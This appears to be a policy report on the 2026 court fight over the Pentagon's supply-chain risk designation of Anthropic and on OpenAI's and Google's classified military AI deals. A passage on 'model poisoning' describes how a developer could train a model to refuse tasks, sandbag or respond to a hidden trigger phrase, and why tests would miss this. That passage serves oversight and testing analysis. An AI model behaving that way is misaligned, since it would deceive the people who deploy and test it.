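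Lin held that Anthropic had a right to see the unclassified case against it and to respond before the Pentagon designated it. Anthropic had learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued. Lin relied on a D.C. Circuit decision issued nine days earlier in favour of Hesai, which the Pentagon had labelled a "Chinese military company".

An answer might have changed the outcome. Michael's main worry was that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation. Two Anthropic executives stated in declarations that the company had no access that would let it do so, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. The government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern".

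Lin read Section 3252 as a law about covert acts, not open arguments over contract terms. The Pentagon also skipped steps that Congress and the Pentagon's own regulations required. Hegseth had to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but Lin found only a standard sentence saying that none was available. The regulations call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic, and finished it one business day after Hegseth announced the result.

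The government had argued that courts owed it great deference on national security. Lin accepted the principle but did not defer, because she found that no official had given a concrete reason to expect sabotage. She also refused the government's request to suspend her ruling for a week.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The judges in Washington were more receptive to the Pentagon from the start. The D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) of 8 April, from Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation while the court considered it. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the military obtained AI during a war, but they agreed to hear the case quickly.

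In a passage quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the D.C. Circuit judges said that Anthropic's refusal prompted the designation, whereas Lin would find that the company's public criticism was a substantial part of the reason. A government may normally stop buying from a company that refuses its terms, so a retaliation claim depends largely on which account a court accepts.

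At the hearing on 19 May, Katsas and Rao doubted that they could second-guess Hegseth. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that they suggested AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the supplier might be reason enough. Whitford's MLex report on the hearing (2026) quotes Henderson calling the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach".

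The court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one on 25 September, in an opinion written by Katsas and joined by Rao. According to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority found "ample support" for the designation in Anthropic's acknowledgment that it builds restrictions into Claude to stop the model from performing certain tasks. From this, Katsas concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic might also change Claude's design to block work that the Pentagon considered necessary and allowed under its contract.

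The majority saw no reason to doubt that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but held that the question under the 2018 Act is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

Henderson dissented. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* describes her dissent as based on the Act's definition of a supply-chain risk. In its summary, she argues that Anthropic met the definition, which is almost certainly an error because that was the majority's position.

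Katsas and Rao wrote that they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. That is plausible for the statutory rulings, because Section 3252 requires an adversary and the 2018 Act, as Katsas and Rao read it, does not require a bad motive. The constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile, because Lin found that the government had violated the First and Fifth Amendments, while Katsas held that Hegseth had not exceeded any constitutional limit.

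The courts may have ruled differently partly because they were judging different measures. Lin considered the designation together with a government-wide ban and an order that would have cut Anthropic off from every defence contractor. She held that these measures went far beyond what a customer does when it changes supplier. A designation that only keeps Claude out of Pentagon work looks much more like a purchasing decision, and courts give the government more discretion over those.

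On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed as open in mid-November.

### What the Pentagon may still exclude

The Section 4713 designation stayed in force from March, and the September ruling upheld it. Mondaq told contractors after Lin's August ruling that the designation was no longer in effect, but that was true only of the Section 3252 designation.

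| Use of Claude | Position after 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| By the Pentagon | The Pentagon may remove Claude and refuse to buy it |
| By contractors, in work for the Pentagon | The Pentagon may prohibit it |
| By contractors, in unrelated business | Allowed, and the government concedes that Hegseth had no power to ban it |
| By civilian agencies | Allowed, though an agency may lawfully choose another supplier |

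The rulings probably changed little about the Pentagon's own use of Claude. Michael said in June that the department had completed about two-thirds of its move to other suppliers, according to MeriTalk, which gave 29 September as the deadline for removing the rest. The effect on contractors is larger, because a firm that uses Claude throughout its business must keep it out of any Pentagon work.

Neither designation restricts civilian testers. The 2018 Act deals with procurement, so if CAISI examines Claude under a voluntary agreement and buys nothing, the Pentagon's exclusion should not apply. A contractor testing Claude for the Pentagon would have a much weaker argument that it is exempt.

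### What a developer can change after delivery

How much control a developer keeps over a model depends on whose computers run it. Customers of the commercial version of Claude send their requests to a service with Anthropic's safeguards attached. The developer of such a service can tighten a classifier, replace the model with a newer one or close an account, and the customer may not notice until something stops working.

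Anthropic has no such control on the Pentagon's classified systems. Michael had warned that Claude could "drift", or get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that a deployed Claude model cannot degrade or change by itself. A model's behaviour comes from its weights, a fixed set of numbers that do not change as people use it.

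The remaining risk is in the next model. Anthropic trains each new version on its own systems, and a developer can train a model to refuse a task, do it badly, or behave differently in response to a particular cue. The government came to rely on this possibility. On 17 March, Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from model updates, and the government's lawyers eventually called the threat "model poisoning".

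Lin treated these changes of position as a sign that the reasons were a pretext. She may well have been right about the motive, but model poisoning is a much better argument than the one it replaced. A developer could actually poison a model, and Katsas later found a similar fear reasonable.

The tests that the Pentagon and its cloud providers already run on each new Claude model are good at finding open refusals. If testers try each type of mission the military expects to run, a model trained to refuse one of them will refuse during the test. Testers could learn more by also running the prompts through a helpful-only version, like those Anthropic has given government evaluators. If only the finished model refused a request, that would suggest a restriction added in training. To check that nobody has swapped the model after approval, the Pentagon could compare a digital fingerprint of the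 approved file with that of the file in use.

Hidden behaviour is much harder to find. A model trained to fail only when its input contains a rare phrase would pass every test that didn't include the phrase. One trained to be slightly worse at choosing targets might seem mediocre. Comparing it with older versions of Claude or rival models would reveal a large drop in quality, but probably not a small one.

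Lin found only that the government had given her no evidence that the Pentagon's tests were inadequate, not that the tests would catch everything. A better-prepared government could have made a fairly strong case that they were inadequate, but the same weakness exists in how anyone tests any frontier model. The government's lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other companies' models.

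The remaining question is whether Anthropic would do it. The Pentagon's best argument is that a company that has said it cannot "in good conscience" allow a use has more reason than its rivals to train its next model against that use. Anthropic's motive is therefore relevant after all, as evidence of what it might do.

Lin answered that open refusal is poor evidence of secret sabotage. Anthropic had stated its limits, argued for them over months and offered to help the Pentagon replace it, whereas a saboteur would more likely have signed the contract and kept quiet. The Pentagon also decides when a new model goes into service, so if it distrusts one, it can keep using the old version while it looks for another supplier. Such distrust is a good reason to change suppliers in an orderly way, but Lin said it did not allow the Pentagon to use this particular law. She did not say that the Pentagon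 had to trust Anthropic.

### Whether refusals can count against their maker

Anthropic's two disputed restrictions were only contract terms, but the D.C. Circuit majority relied instead on the company's general practice of training limits into Claude. Under the September ruling, a developer's safety training can therefore support a supply-chain designation, even if the developer had good reasons for that training.

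Taken literally, this reasoning could apply to every leading developer, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. If motive is irrelevant, a refusal meant to stop an amateur from growing a dangerous pathogen could count the same as one meant to obstruct the military. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran into refusals of the first kind in its work in 2025.

A developer that wants military contracts could respond by training all its models to refuse less. More likely, it would keep a separate version for the government, as Anthropic already does. The public version would then keep its refusals, but outside testing would be less informative. If CAISI examines the commercial model, it learns little about how a government version with different training will behave, and soldiers will use the government version.

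The strongest reply is that the ruling covers less than its language suggests. Katsas and Rao upheld a decision about one supplier that had openly disagreed with its customer over what the model should do. The feared change also had to affect work that the Pentagon considered both necessary and permitted by contract. A refusal that both sides knew about and accepted when they signed does not fit that description. A supplier that the Pentagon excludes loses defence business but can still train its commercial models as it likes. A military also has good reason to avoid a tool that may refuse a lawful order.

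This reply works well for refusals that exist when the contract is signed, but less well for later ones. When safety evaluators find that a model gives dangerous help with some task, the developer is supposed to train the next version to refuse it. If the Pentagon considers that task part of its contract, the developer will have done what the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear. Telling the Pentagon about each new restriction before delivery would remove the secrecy and let it keep the older model or ask for an exception. Some legal risk would remain, since the majority's test does not seem to depend on secrecy.

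### Whether candour carries a legal risk

Anthropic told the Pentagon privately, and wrote publicly, that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The government argued that statements connected to a contract negotiation were not protected speech. Lin rejected this argument and held that both the private and public warnings were protected because the limits of government use of AI are a matter of public concern.

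She also heard from others who might voice similar views. In a brief supporting Anthropic, 38 employees of major AI companies wrote that the government's actions discouraged professional debate among the people who best understand the technology. Trade associations reported that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only brief supporting the Pentagon in Washington, accepted that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objected to a supplier becoming embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

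But even when the government may not punish a company for a statement, a court can still use the statement as evidence. The D.C. Circuit majority relied on Anthropic's own account of how it restricts Claude. A cautious lawyer at another developer could conclude that the company should disclose less about its refusal training, both publicly and to agencies. That would hurt government testing, which relies on such disclosures.

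Questions about how the military uses a model may be riskier still. Michael held it against Anthropic that one of its executives had questioned a use of Claude during active operations. Lin wrote that asking probing questions does not make a supplier a potential adversary, but her ruling came almost six months after his memorandum. An engineer who suspects that a model has performed badly in an operation may now hesitate to ask about it, even though such questions are among the few ways a developer can learn how its model behaves in the field.

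The argument for disclosure is that silence would carry greater legal and technical risks. The Pentagon said it feared changes made "surreptitiously". A developer that has disclosed every restriction it trained into a model has a good answer to that charge, and has given the buyer's testers a list to check. Lin also did not describe any use of safety-test results against Anthropic. The only analysis behind the Section 3252 designation was Michael's memorandum, which relied on the negotiations, press coverage and general claims about AI.

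That is some comfort to developers, although Michael wrote the memorandum so quickly that he may not have looked for test results. An official with more time could ask a testing centre for its files. A written rule against using information supplied for safety testing in procurement decisions would deal with much of this risk. But the Pentagon would need to know if testers found a backdoor, so the rule would need an exception for evidence of deliberate tampering.

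## OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

On 27 February 2026, the day the president ordered agencies to stop using Claude, OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models in classified settings "for all lawful purposes". Anthropic had just lost the government's business in a dispute over almost the same wording. OpenAI claims that its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's, because it controls the safeguards and keeps its own staff involved.

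### The terms

OpenAI published its account and some of the contract language the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The company named three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. The first two resemble the restrictions that Anthropic had defended.

The contract language is narrower than the red lines. The model may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If no rule requires human control of a particular weapon, the clause does not bar the model from independently directing it. Directive 3000.09 uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", and lawyers could dispute whether that means control. The term on high-stakes decisions likewise applies only where existing rules require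 a human's approval.

The contract also cites the directive's requirement for "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" before the military deploys AI in an autonomous or semi-autonomous system. These tests show whether a system works as intended in realistic conditions. The published language does not mention CAISI or pre-release testing.

On surveillance, the first version required intelligence work involving "private information" to comply with the Fourth Amendment, several statutes and Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on intelligence collection. It ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. It also barred use for domestic law enforcement except as permitted by law, including the Posse Comitatus Act, which limits the use of the military for policing.

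Critics soon noticed a gap in the agreement's wording. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the term "private information" would have left out location and web-browsing data, which brokers sell openly. On 2 March, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced two more sentences for the agreement. The first bars anyone from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". In the second, the Pentagon accepts that this prohibits deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

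By then users were uninstalling ChatGPT in protest, and Altman admitted the original rollout had been "opportunistic and sloppy", according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI amends Pentagon deal after backlash over surveillance concerns* (2026).

The amendment weakens the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. Amodei's main example of lawful surveillance that a contract should exclude was using AI to combine records the government had bought. Three days after Hegseth designated Anthropic on X, his department accepted a limit on that practice from OpenAI. The government can buy much of this data without a warrant, so a ban on using it to track Americans goes further than existing law. The Pentagon could still argue that the new sentences only clarify what the law already requires, since they begin with "consistent with applicable laws".

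OpenAI also announced that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies would not use the service. Fortune (2026) reported that Katrina Mulligan, the company's head of national security partnerships, named the National Security Agency (NSA), the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency. This exclusion may protect Americans more than the new wording does, because these agencies do much of the Pentagon's intelligence analysis. It is less secure, though, because it is not in the two sentences that OpenAI published. According to the company's post, serving those agencies would take a new agreement, but Altman spoke of a "follow-on modification", which sounds easier to get.

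### Contract terms, technical controls and cleared engineers

OpenAI relies on three kinds of limit, which differ in who controls them and what happens when someone breaks them.

| Limit | Who can change it | Who would notice a breach | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract term | OpenAI and the Pentagon together, though Congress or the president can change the rules it cites | Pentagon staff, or outsiders after a leak | OpenAI can end the contract |
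| Technical control | OpenAI | OpenAI, if its classifiers recognise the request | OpenAI can block the request or tighten its safeguards |
| Cleared engineers | OpenAI assigns them, and the government controls their clearances and access | The engineers, in the work they can see | They can object or alert cleared colleagues |

OpenAI complained that other developers had weakened their guardrails and relied on usage policies. The complaint was fair at least about Anthropic, which had to rely almost entirely on contract terms because it could not see or block the Pentagon's requests to Claude Gov.

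OpenAI keeps its models in the cloud, not on "edge" devices such as the computer inside a drone. It runs and updates the classifiers itself, and says it will not supply a version without safety training. The company argues that this rules out fully autonomous weapons, because they would need a model running on an edge device. That argument is strong for weapons that must keep working after an enemy jams their radio link. But a weapon with a working link could receive its targets from a model in a data centre, and OpenAI would then depend on its classifiers and the contract's wording to prevent this.

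This arrangement gives OpenAI more power over the military's AI than Anthropic had, because OpenAI can update the classifiers on a service the Pentagon is using, whereas Anthropic could not change a deployed model. If a new classifier blocked lawful requests during an operation, even by accident, soldiers would face the kind of failure that Michael feared from Anthropic.

The Pentagon had apparently decided to tolerate that risk. It may have trusted OpenAI because the company accepted its authority over lawful uses, which would be a reasonable basis for giving the company more access. But this makes it harder to believe that technical access was the Pentagon's main objection to Anthropic.

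OpenAI can also loosen a technical control without amending the contract or telling the public, and the Pentagon may want it to. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates", citing government records that The Intercept, a news site, obtained by suing. According to Direct Message News' *The Pentagon asked OpenAI for 'minimal refusal rates' in a $200M contract* (2026), the request concerned a $200 million contract, and OpenAI responded that the phrase was not in the version it signed. Even without such a clause, a supplier that hopes for more work has a reason to keep refusals low.

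As a third limit, OpenAI promised "forward-deployed" engineers with security clearances, who would help the government use the models, and cleared safety and alignment researchers "in the loop". The published terms do not specify how many of these staff there will be, whether they will read requests as they arrive, or whether they can stop a request.

These employees could be valuable for safety research. Developers rarely learn how their models fail in classified work, and a cleared researcher could see those failures and help correct them. The role also creates a conflict of interest, because an engineer at an agency is there to make the product useful to the agency's staff and needs their cooperation to see how it is used.

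### An analyst with purchased location data

Suppose an analyst in the security office of a military base in the United States buys a month of phone location records from a broker. The records contain device numbers instead of names, but a phone that spends every night at one address usually belongs to someone who lives there. The analyst asks OpenAI's model to match the phones to people and list the places each person visits.

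Under the wording of 28 February, the analyst had a decent argument that the request was allowed. The records were on sale to anyone, so perhaps they were not "private information", and a study of one area was arguably not "unconstrained". Since 2 March the request has been a fairly clear breach, because it is deliberate tracking of Americans with purchased data that can identify them. But the contract cannot stop the model from answering, so someone has to notice the breach before anyone can act on it.

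The case is less clear if the analyst is looking for foreign spies. He might load the records of every phone near the base and search them for a few suspicious patterns, producing a map of thousands of Americans' movements in the process. He could say that he never "intentionally" surveilled Americans. The word sensibly protects staff who come across an American's data by accident, but it could also allow large collections with a foreign purpose.

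Keeping the model in the cloud doesn't prevent this kind of analysis, which can run in a data centre. OpenAI's classifiers might block a request that mentions Americans, home addresses and tracking. They would have more trouble with a request to group numbered points by where they are overnight, which could be part of a traffic study. The analyst could also ask for a general program that groups location data and run it on his own computer, without sending the records to OpenAI. A classifier strict enough to block all these requests would also block a lot of legitimate mapping work.

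A cleared engineer who helped build the analyst's tool would probably understand it immediately because she would know where the data came from and what the office wanted. An engineer assigned to a different project might never hear of it. An engineer who did notice could object to the analyst's superiors or tell cleared colleagues at OpenAI. Secrecy rules would probably stop her from giving the details to a journalist, or to a company lawyer without a clearance.

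OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government violated the terms, "as with any contract". But its managers had just seen the government try to cut a competitor off from every defence contractor after a disagreement over terms, so they would probably respond to a violation first by complaining privately and tightening a classifier, and might never go further.

The amendment matters most here because an engineer who objects to the project can now point to a sentence that the Pentagon accepted. Before 2 March, she would have relied on her own view of what counts as private.

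### Whether terms tied to existing law add anything

Most of the legal criticism concerned OpenAI's reliance on laws and policies the government can change. A critic quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) said nothing OpenAI had released would prevent changes to the policies the contract cites. For example, Hegseth could rewrite Directive 3000.09 and then argue that a newly permitted weapon satisfied the contract.

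OpenAI answers that the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so the Pentagon must follow the current standards even if the rules change. The published language supports this only in part. It cites the version of Directive 3000.09 dated 25 January 2023, but only for the testing requirement. The sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. The published language cites the surveillance statutes by their usual names, such as the National Security Act of 1947, which Congress has amended many times. Unpublished clauses may fix the remaining rules in place, but OpenAI could have settled the question by publishing those clauses.

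Critics also objected that current law allows too much. Mike Masnick, founder of the technology blog Techdirt, argued that the agreement "absolutely does allow for domestic surveillance". He pointed to Executive Order 12333, under which intelligence agencies collect communications abroad and can incidentally pick up Americans' messages. OpenAI replied that the Pentagon considered mass domestic surveillance illegal, had no plans for it, and had agreed to make the exclusion explicit.

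Masnick was objecting to the original text. The amendment addresses his objection to deliberate tracking, and excluding the intelligence agencies helps for as long as the exclusion stays in place, but incidental collection is still not covered.

Townhall reported that almost 500 OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's refusal to relax its two restrictions. Amodei went further than the letter in his leaked internal message, which included an accusation of lying.

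The criticism is strongest on weapons. The amendment changed only the surveillance terms, so the contract still requires human control only where other rules do, and OpenAI's promise depends mainly on its technical controls. Yet the company still describes the limit as absolute. On 8 July it published national security principles stating that its Pentagon contracts allow "no use" of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The principles also state that companies should help inform decisions about military AI, "not make them alone", and OpenAI says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses.

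### OpenAI's position on Anthropic

OpenAI opposed the supply-chain risk designation and says it told the government so. It asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI developer and to try to resolve its dispute with Anthropic. It called the situation "a very bad way" to begin closer cooperation between the government and the industry, and said it did not know why Anthropic could not reach the same deal.

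OpenAI had an interest in saying this because it had just taken on classified work while a competitor was being forced out, and many of its users and employees were angry. It also had good reason to mean it, since any precedent for designating an American developer over its safeguards could later apply to OpenAI, which had kept more control over its safeguards than Anthropic had.

Accepting the Pentagon's terms in February evidently did not excuse OpenAI from security testing. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the company's product for unclassified use was tested for months before the Pentagon approved it on 31 August.

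### The draft clause for civilian contracts

OpenAI negotiated its terms with one customer, the Pentagon, while the General Services Administration (GSA) tried to write standard terms for AI that agencies buy through its contracts. The GSA released a first draft on 6 March, a week after the president's order.

GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have required contracting officers to put the clause in every solicitation and contract for AI capabilities. The clause would have given the government a licence to use a contractor's system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) explained that it would also have overridden other contract terms on AI, including the seller's terms of service. A developer's usage restrictions would therefore have had no force under these contracts where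 they conflicted with the clause. Because the clause applied to GSA's contracts, it would not have changed OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon.

Law firms linked the draft to the Anthropic dispute. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* discussed the two together for contractors. The draft is dated February 2026, so GSA was probably working on it before the president's order. Given the timing, the dispute may have sped up the draft, but the idea behind it was older, since Hegseth had made the same demand of military suppliers in January.

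GSA took comments until 3 April and published a much-revised version on 17 June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes a retreat from the sweeping licence. The new draft also protects contractors' trade secrets, caps what they would owe for decommissioning a system, and gives them written notice and a chance to fix a problem before the government terminates a contract for cause. It replaces a ban on all foreign AI components with a preference for American language models.

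The clause's new title refers to safeguarding data within large language models, and Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) describes duties for contractors who process government data with such models. GSA revised the clause in response to comments on the first draft, according to *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). The clause was still a proposal at the end of June, when GSA was preparing a public listening session for 14 July.

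Contractors persuaded GSA, a civilian agency, to drop the kind of language that Anthropic could not get the Pentagon to drop. Their task was easier because they were commenting on a draft as a group, and no official had publicly put his authority behind the wording.

### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

Congress could settle some of these questions for every supplier through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defence policy. On 8 June, Coons and Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, introduced a bill that shows what such rules might look like. In the announcement, Coons criticised "threatening our cutting-edge companies with legal and economic punishment" (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026), so the Anthropic dispute was plainly one of his reasons.

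The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026) would order the Pentagon to use AI as fully as practicable. It would also prohibit the Pentagon from using AI for warrantless "monitoring, tracking, profiling, or targeting" of people it reasonably believes to be in the United States. An analyst using AI to track such people through their phone records would need a warrant, regardless of which company's model he used or what that company's contract allowed.

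The bill would also protect a different group of people than OpenAI's amendment does. The amendment covers "U.S. persons and nationals", so it excludes a foreign tourist whose phone passes the base. The bill would protect the tourist but not an American living abroad.

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence act on 10 June, which includes provisions that largely follow this bill. The Republican majority accepted them as part of the base text. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the provisions are less specific about domestic surveillance than other Democratic senators' proposals. NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI* reported that one of those senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, also wanted to ban most fully autonomous weapons.

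The committee's rules on weapons are more detailed. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. The Pentagon would not be allowed to let AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon. The text largely endorses autonomous weapons under these conditions, so it would not enact Anthropic's restriction. But it would make OpenAI's contract more specific, because the promise not to direct weapons applies where the law requires human control, and the law would now define much of what human control involves.

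The text would also make the Pentagon's existing reviews of autonomous weapons a legal requirement and set criteria for testing the weapons. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would have to check that systems work in realistic conditions against an adversary that adapts. In the same year, the Pentagon proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. A new database would collect failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If the Pentagon shared it with developers, it could give them some of the field evidence they lack.

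The House narrowly passed its own version of the FY 2027 defense policy bill on 22 July. The bill includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The subcommittee text from the House Armed Services Committee also had sections on deploying AI models quickly and on updating the policy for autonomous systems.

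In the Senate, Democrats blocked debate on 14 July because of the war with Iran and the size of the defence budget, not the AI provisions. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported that leaders of the two armed services committees were still negotiating a compromise after Thanksgiving. If Congress does not enact one by 3 January 2027, both bills expire and the next Congress would have to start again under the Democrats, who won both chambers in November. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) lists Reed as next in line to chair the Senate committee.

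## Google: from Project Maven to classified work

On 27 April 2026, two months after OpenAI's agreement, Google also agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose on classified networks. In 2018 Google had given up a narrower military contract after its staff protested, and publicly promised not to build AI for weapons. It withdrew that promise in February 2025.

### Project Maven and the 2018 principles

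Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) explains that Google's contract was for machine learning that could identify and classify objects in images. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, describes this analysis as part of the military's targeting work, although the software did not fire weapons.

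About 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against the Project Maven contract, and several resigned. Google's managers resisted at first, then let the contract lapse. Palantir took over the work, which has since grown into a $13 billion programme, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that by 2026 the military was using Palantir's version, with support from Claude, to select targets in the war with Iran.

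After Maven, Google published AI principles in which it promised not to develop weapons, or technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury", as quoted in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). It also ruled out surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

The surveillance exclusion prohibited more than an any-lawful-use clause would, because a government's laws may permit surveillance that violates international norms. The injury exclusion applied most clearly to purpose-built systems, such as missile-guidance software. How it would apply to Gemini is less clear, because Gemini is a general-purpose model whose principal purpose is not to hurt anyone. Google might have argued that the 2018 text let it sell Gemini to the military as long as nobody built the model into a weapon.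 It did not need that argument in 2026, because it had already removed both exclusions.

### The revision of February 2025

Google had returned to military work well before it changed the principles. It won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, The Next Web noted. In 2024, nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, signed a letter asking Google to drop its military contracts. TIME, which saw the letter, described a dispute between DeepMind and Google's Cloud business, which was selling DeepMind's AI to governments and militaries even though the laboratory had pledged never to work on military technology.

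In February 2025 Google removed the two exclusions from its website. Its current principles include human oversight and alignment with international law and human rights, according to Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind employees resign over Pentagon AI deals, citing ethical concerns*. An outsider who learned of a contract could check it against the old list of things Google would not build. The current principles instead describe how Google intends to work, and Google largely judges for itself whether its oversight is good enough.

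Google justified the change by citing global competition over AI, as IBTimes UK's *Incredibly Ashamed* reported, and argued that democracies should lead the technology's development. These are reasons to work with democratic governments on defence, but they do much less to explain why Google dropped its exclusion of surveillance that violates international norms, since a democracy can compete without such surveillance.

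Google won one of the Pentagon's four $200 million awards that July. Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* reports that in December Google agreed to put Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for its staff. Quartz (2026) reported that by March 2026 Google had also committed to supplying AI agents for unclassified work.

### What is known of the classified agreement

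The text of the 2026 agreement is still secret. The Intercept sued for the Pentagon's AI contracts and obtained more than 400 pages, but by September the government had not handed over Google's document for classified networks. In Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026), Google and a Pentagon official confirmed that the deal existed and amended an earlier contract. Most of the other details come from The Information, a technology news site, which cited an unnamed person familiar with the deal. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cites a source who confirmed the "all lawful use" term. The Financial Times' *Google told staff it is ‘proud’ of Pentagon AI contract* also describes the terms, citing people familiar with the contract.

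| Reported term | Who confirmed it |
|---|---|
| The Pentagon may use Google's AI for classified work | Google and a Pentagon official |
| Google provides access to its commercial models, including on its own infrastructure | A Google spokesperson |
| The Pentagon may use the AI for any lawful government purpose | Unnamed people |
| The AI "should not be used for" mass surveillance at home or autonomous weapons without "appropriate" human oversight | Unnamed people, though Google publicly supports the same limits |
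| Google has no right "to control or veto" lawful operational decisions | Unnamed people |
| Google helps adjust its safety filters at the government's request | One unnamed person |

During the talks, The Information's *Google and Pentagon Discuss Classified AI Deal* reported that Google had proposed language to prevent both uses unless there was "appropriate" human oversight and control. The reported final wording uses "should not", which, unlike "shall not", "imposes no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon", Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, said in comments quoted in Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*. He also told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee some protection against domestic surveillance, while Google's did not.

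"Appropriate human oversight" is also vague. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, said the phrase does not necessarily require a person to be involved between the identification of a target and the order to fire. Even a person in that position may catch few mistakes. Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, warned that an operator with hundreds of AI-selected targets and little time can hardly check them properly. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*, which quotes her, adds that the reporting does not establish that Google's models independently select targets.

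In 2025 contracts whose text is partly public, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all agreed to brief the Pentagon on how their models perform and to run "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises" about coming models. The Pentagon could give them datasets for testing models on military tasks. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that relying on companies to report their own products' risks creates a conflict of interest, and called for independent assessment. The briefings may still be useful, because a developer knows about its next model before anyone else does. But they are part of a purchase contract, so the Pentagon could lose them when it stops buying from a company.

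### Adjusting the safety filters

The reported clause on safety filters is the most directly relevant to testing. Google reportedly agreed to help the government adjust its filters, whereas OpenAI says it kept full control of its safeguards. Bullock read the clause as requiring Google to remove any safeguard that blocks a lawful purpose, and lawful purposes could sometimes include mass surveillance or autonomous targeting.

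The clause may have an ordinary purpose, such as fixing refusals like those the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention encountered with Claude. But if Google also has no say over lawful operations, it seems to have no grounds to refuse a request. The clause may not cover every safeguard, either. A filter is usually separate from the model and can be loosened in an afternoon, but a refusal trained into Gemini would remain until Google retrained the model or supplied another version.

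If Google loosens Gemini's filters for the Pentagon after a government tester has measured how well they work, the results will no longer apply to the system that soldiers use. Tests of what Gemini can do with its safeguards off would still be valid. The contract clauses reported in the press do not require anyone to tell the testers about the change or to repeat the tests.

### The staff letter and management's answer

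On the day Google signed the deal, more than 560 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, sent its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, a letter opposing it. The number of signatories later reached about a thousand. They argued that in classified work even Google's representatives could not know how the military used its AI. They wrote that the only way to be sure it did no harm was "to reject any classified workloads". They asked for more than Anthropic, which had supplied Claude for classified work and objected to only two uses.

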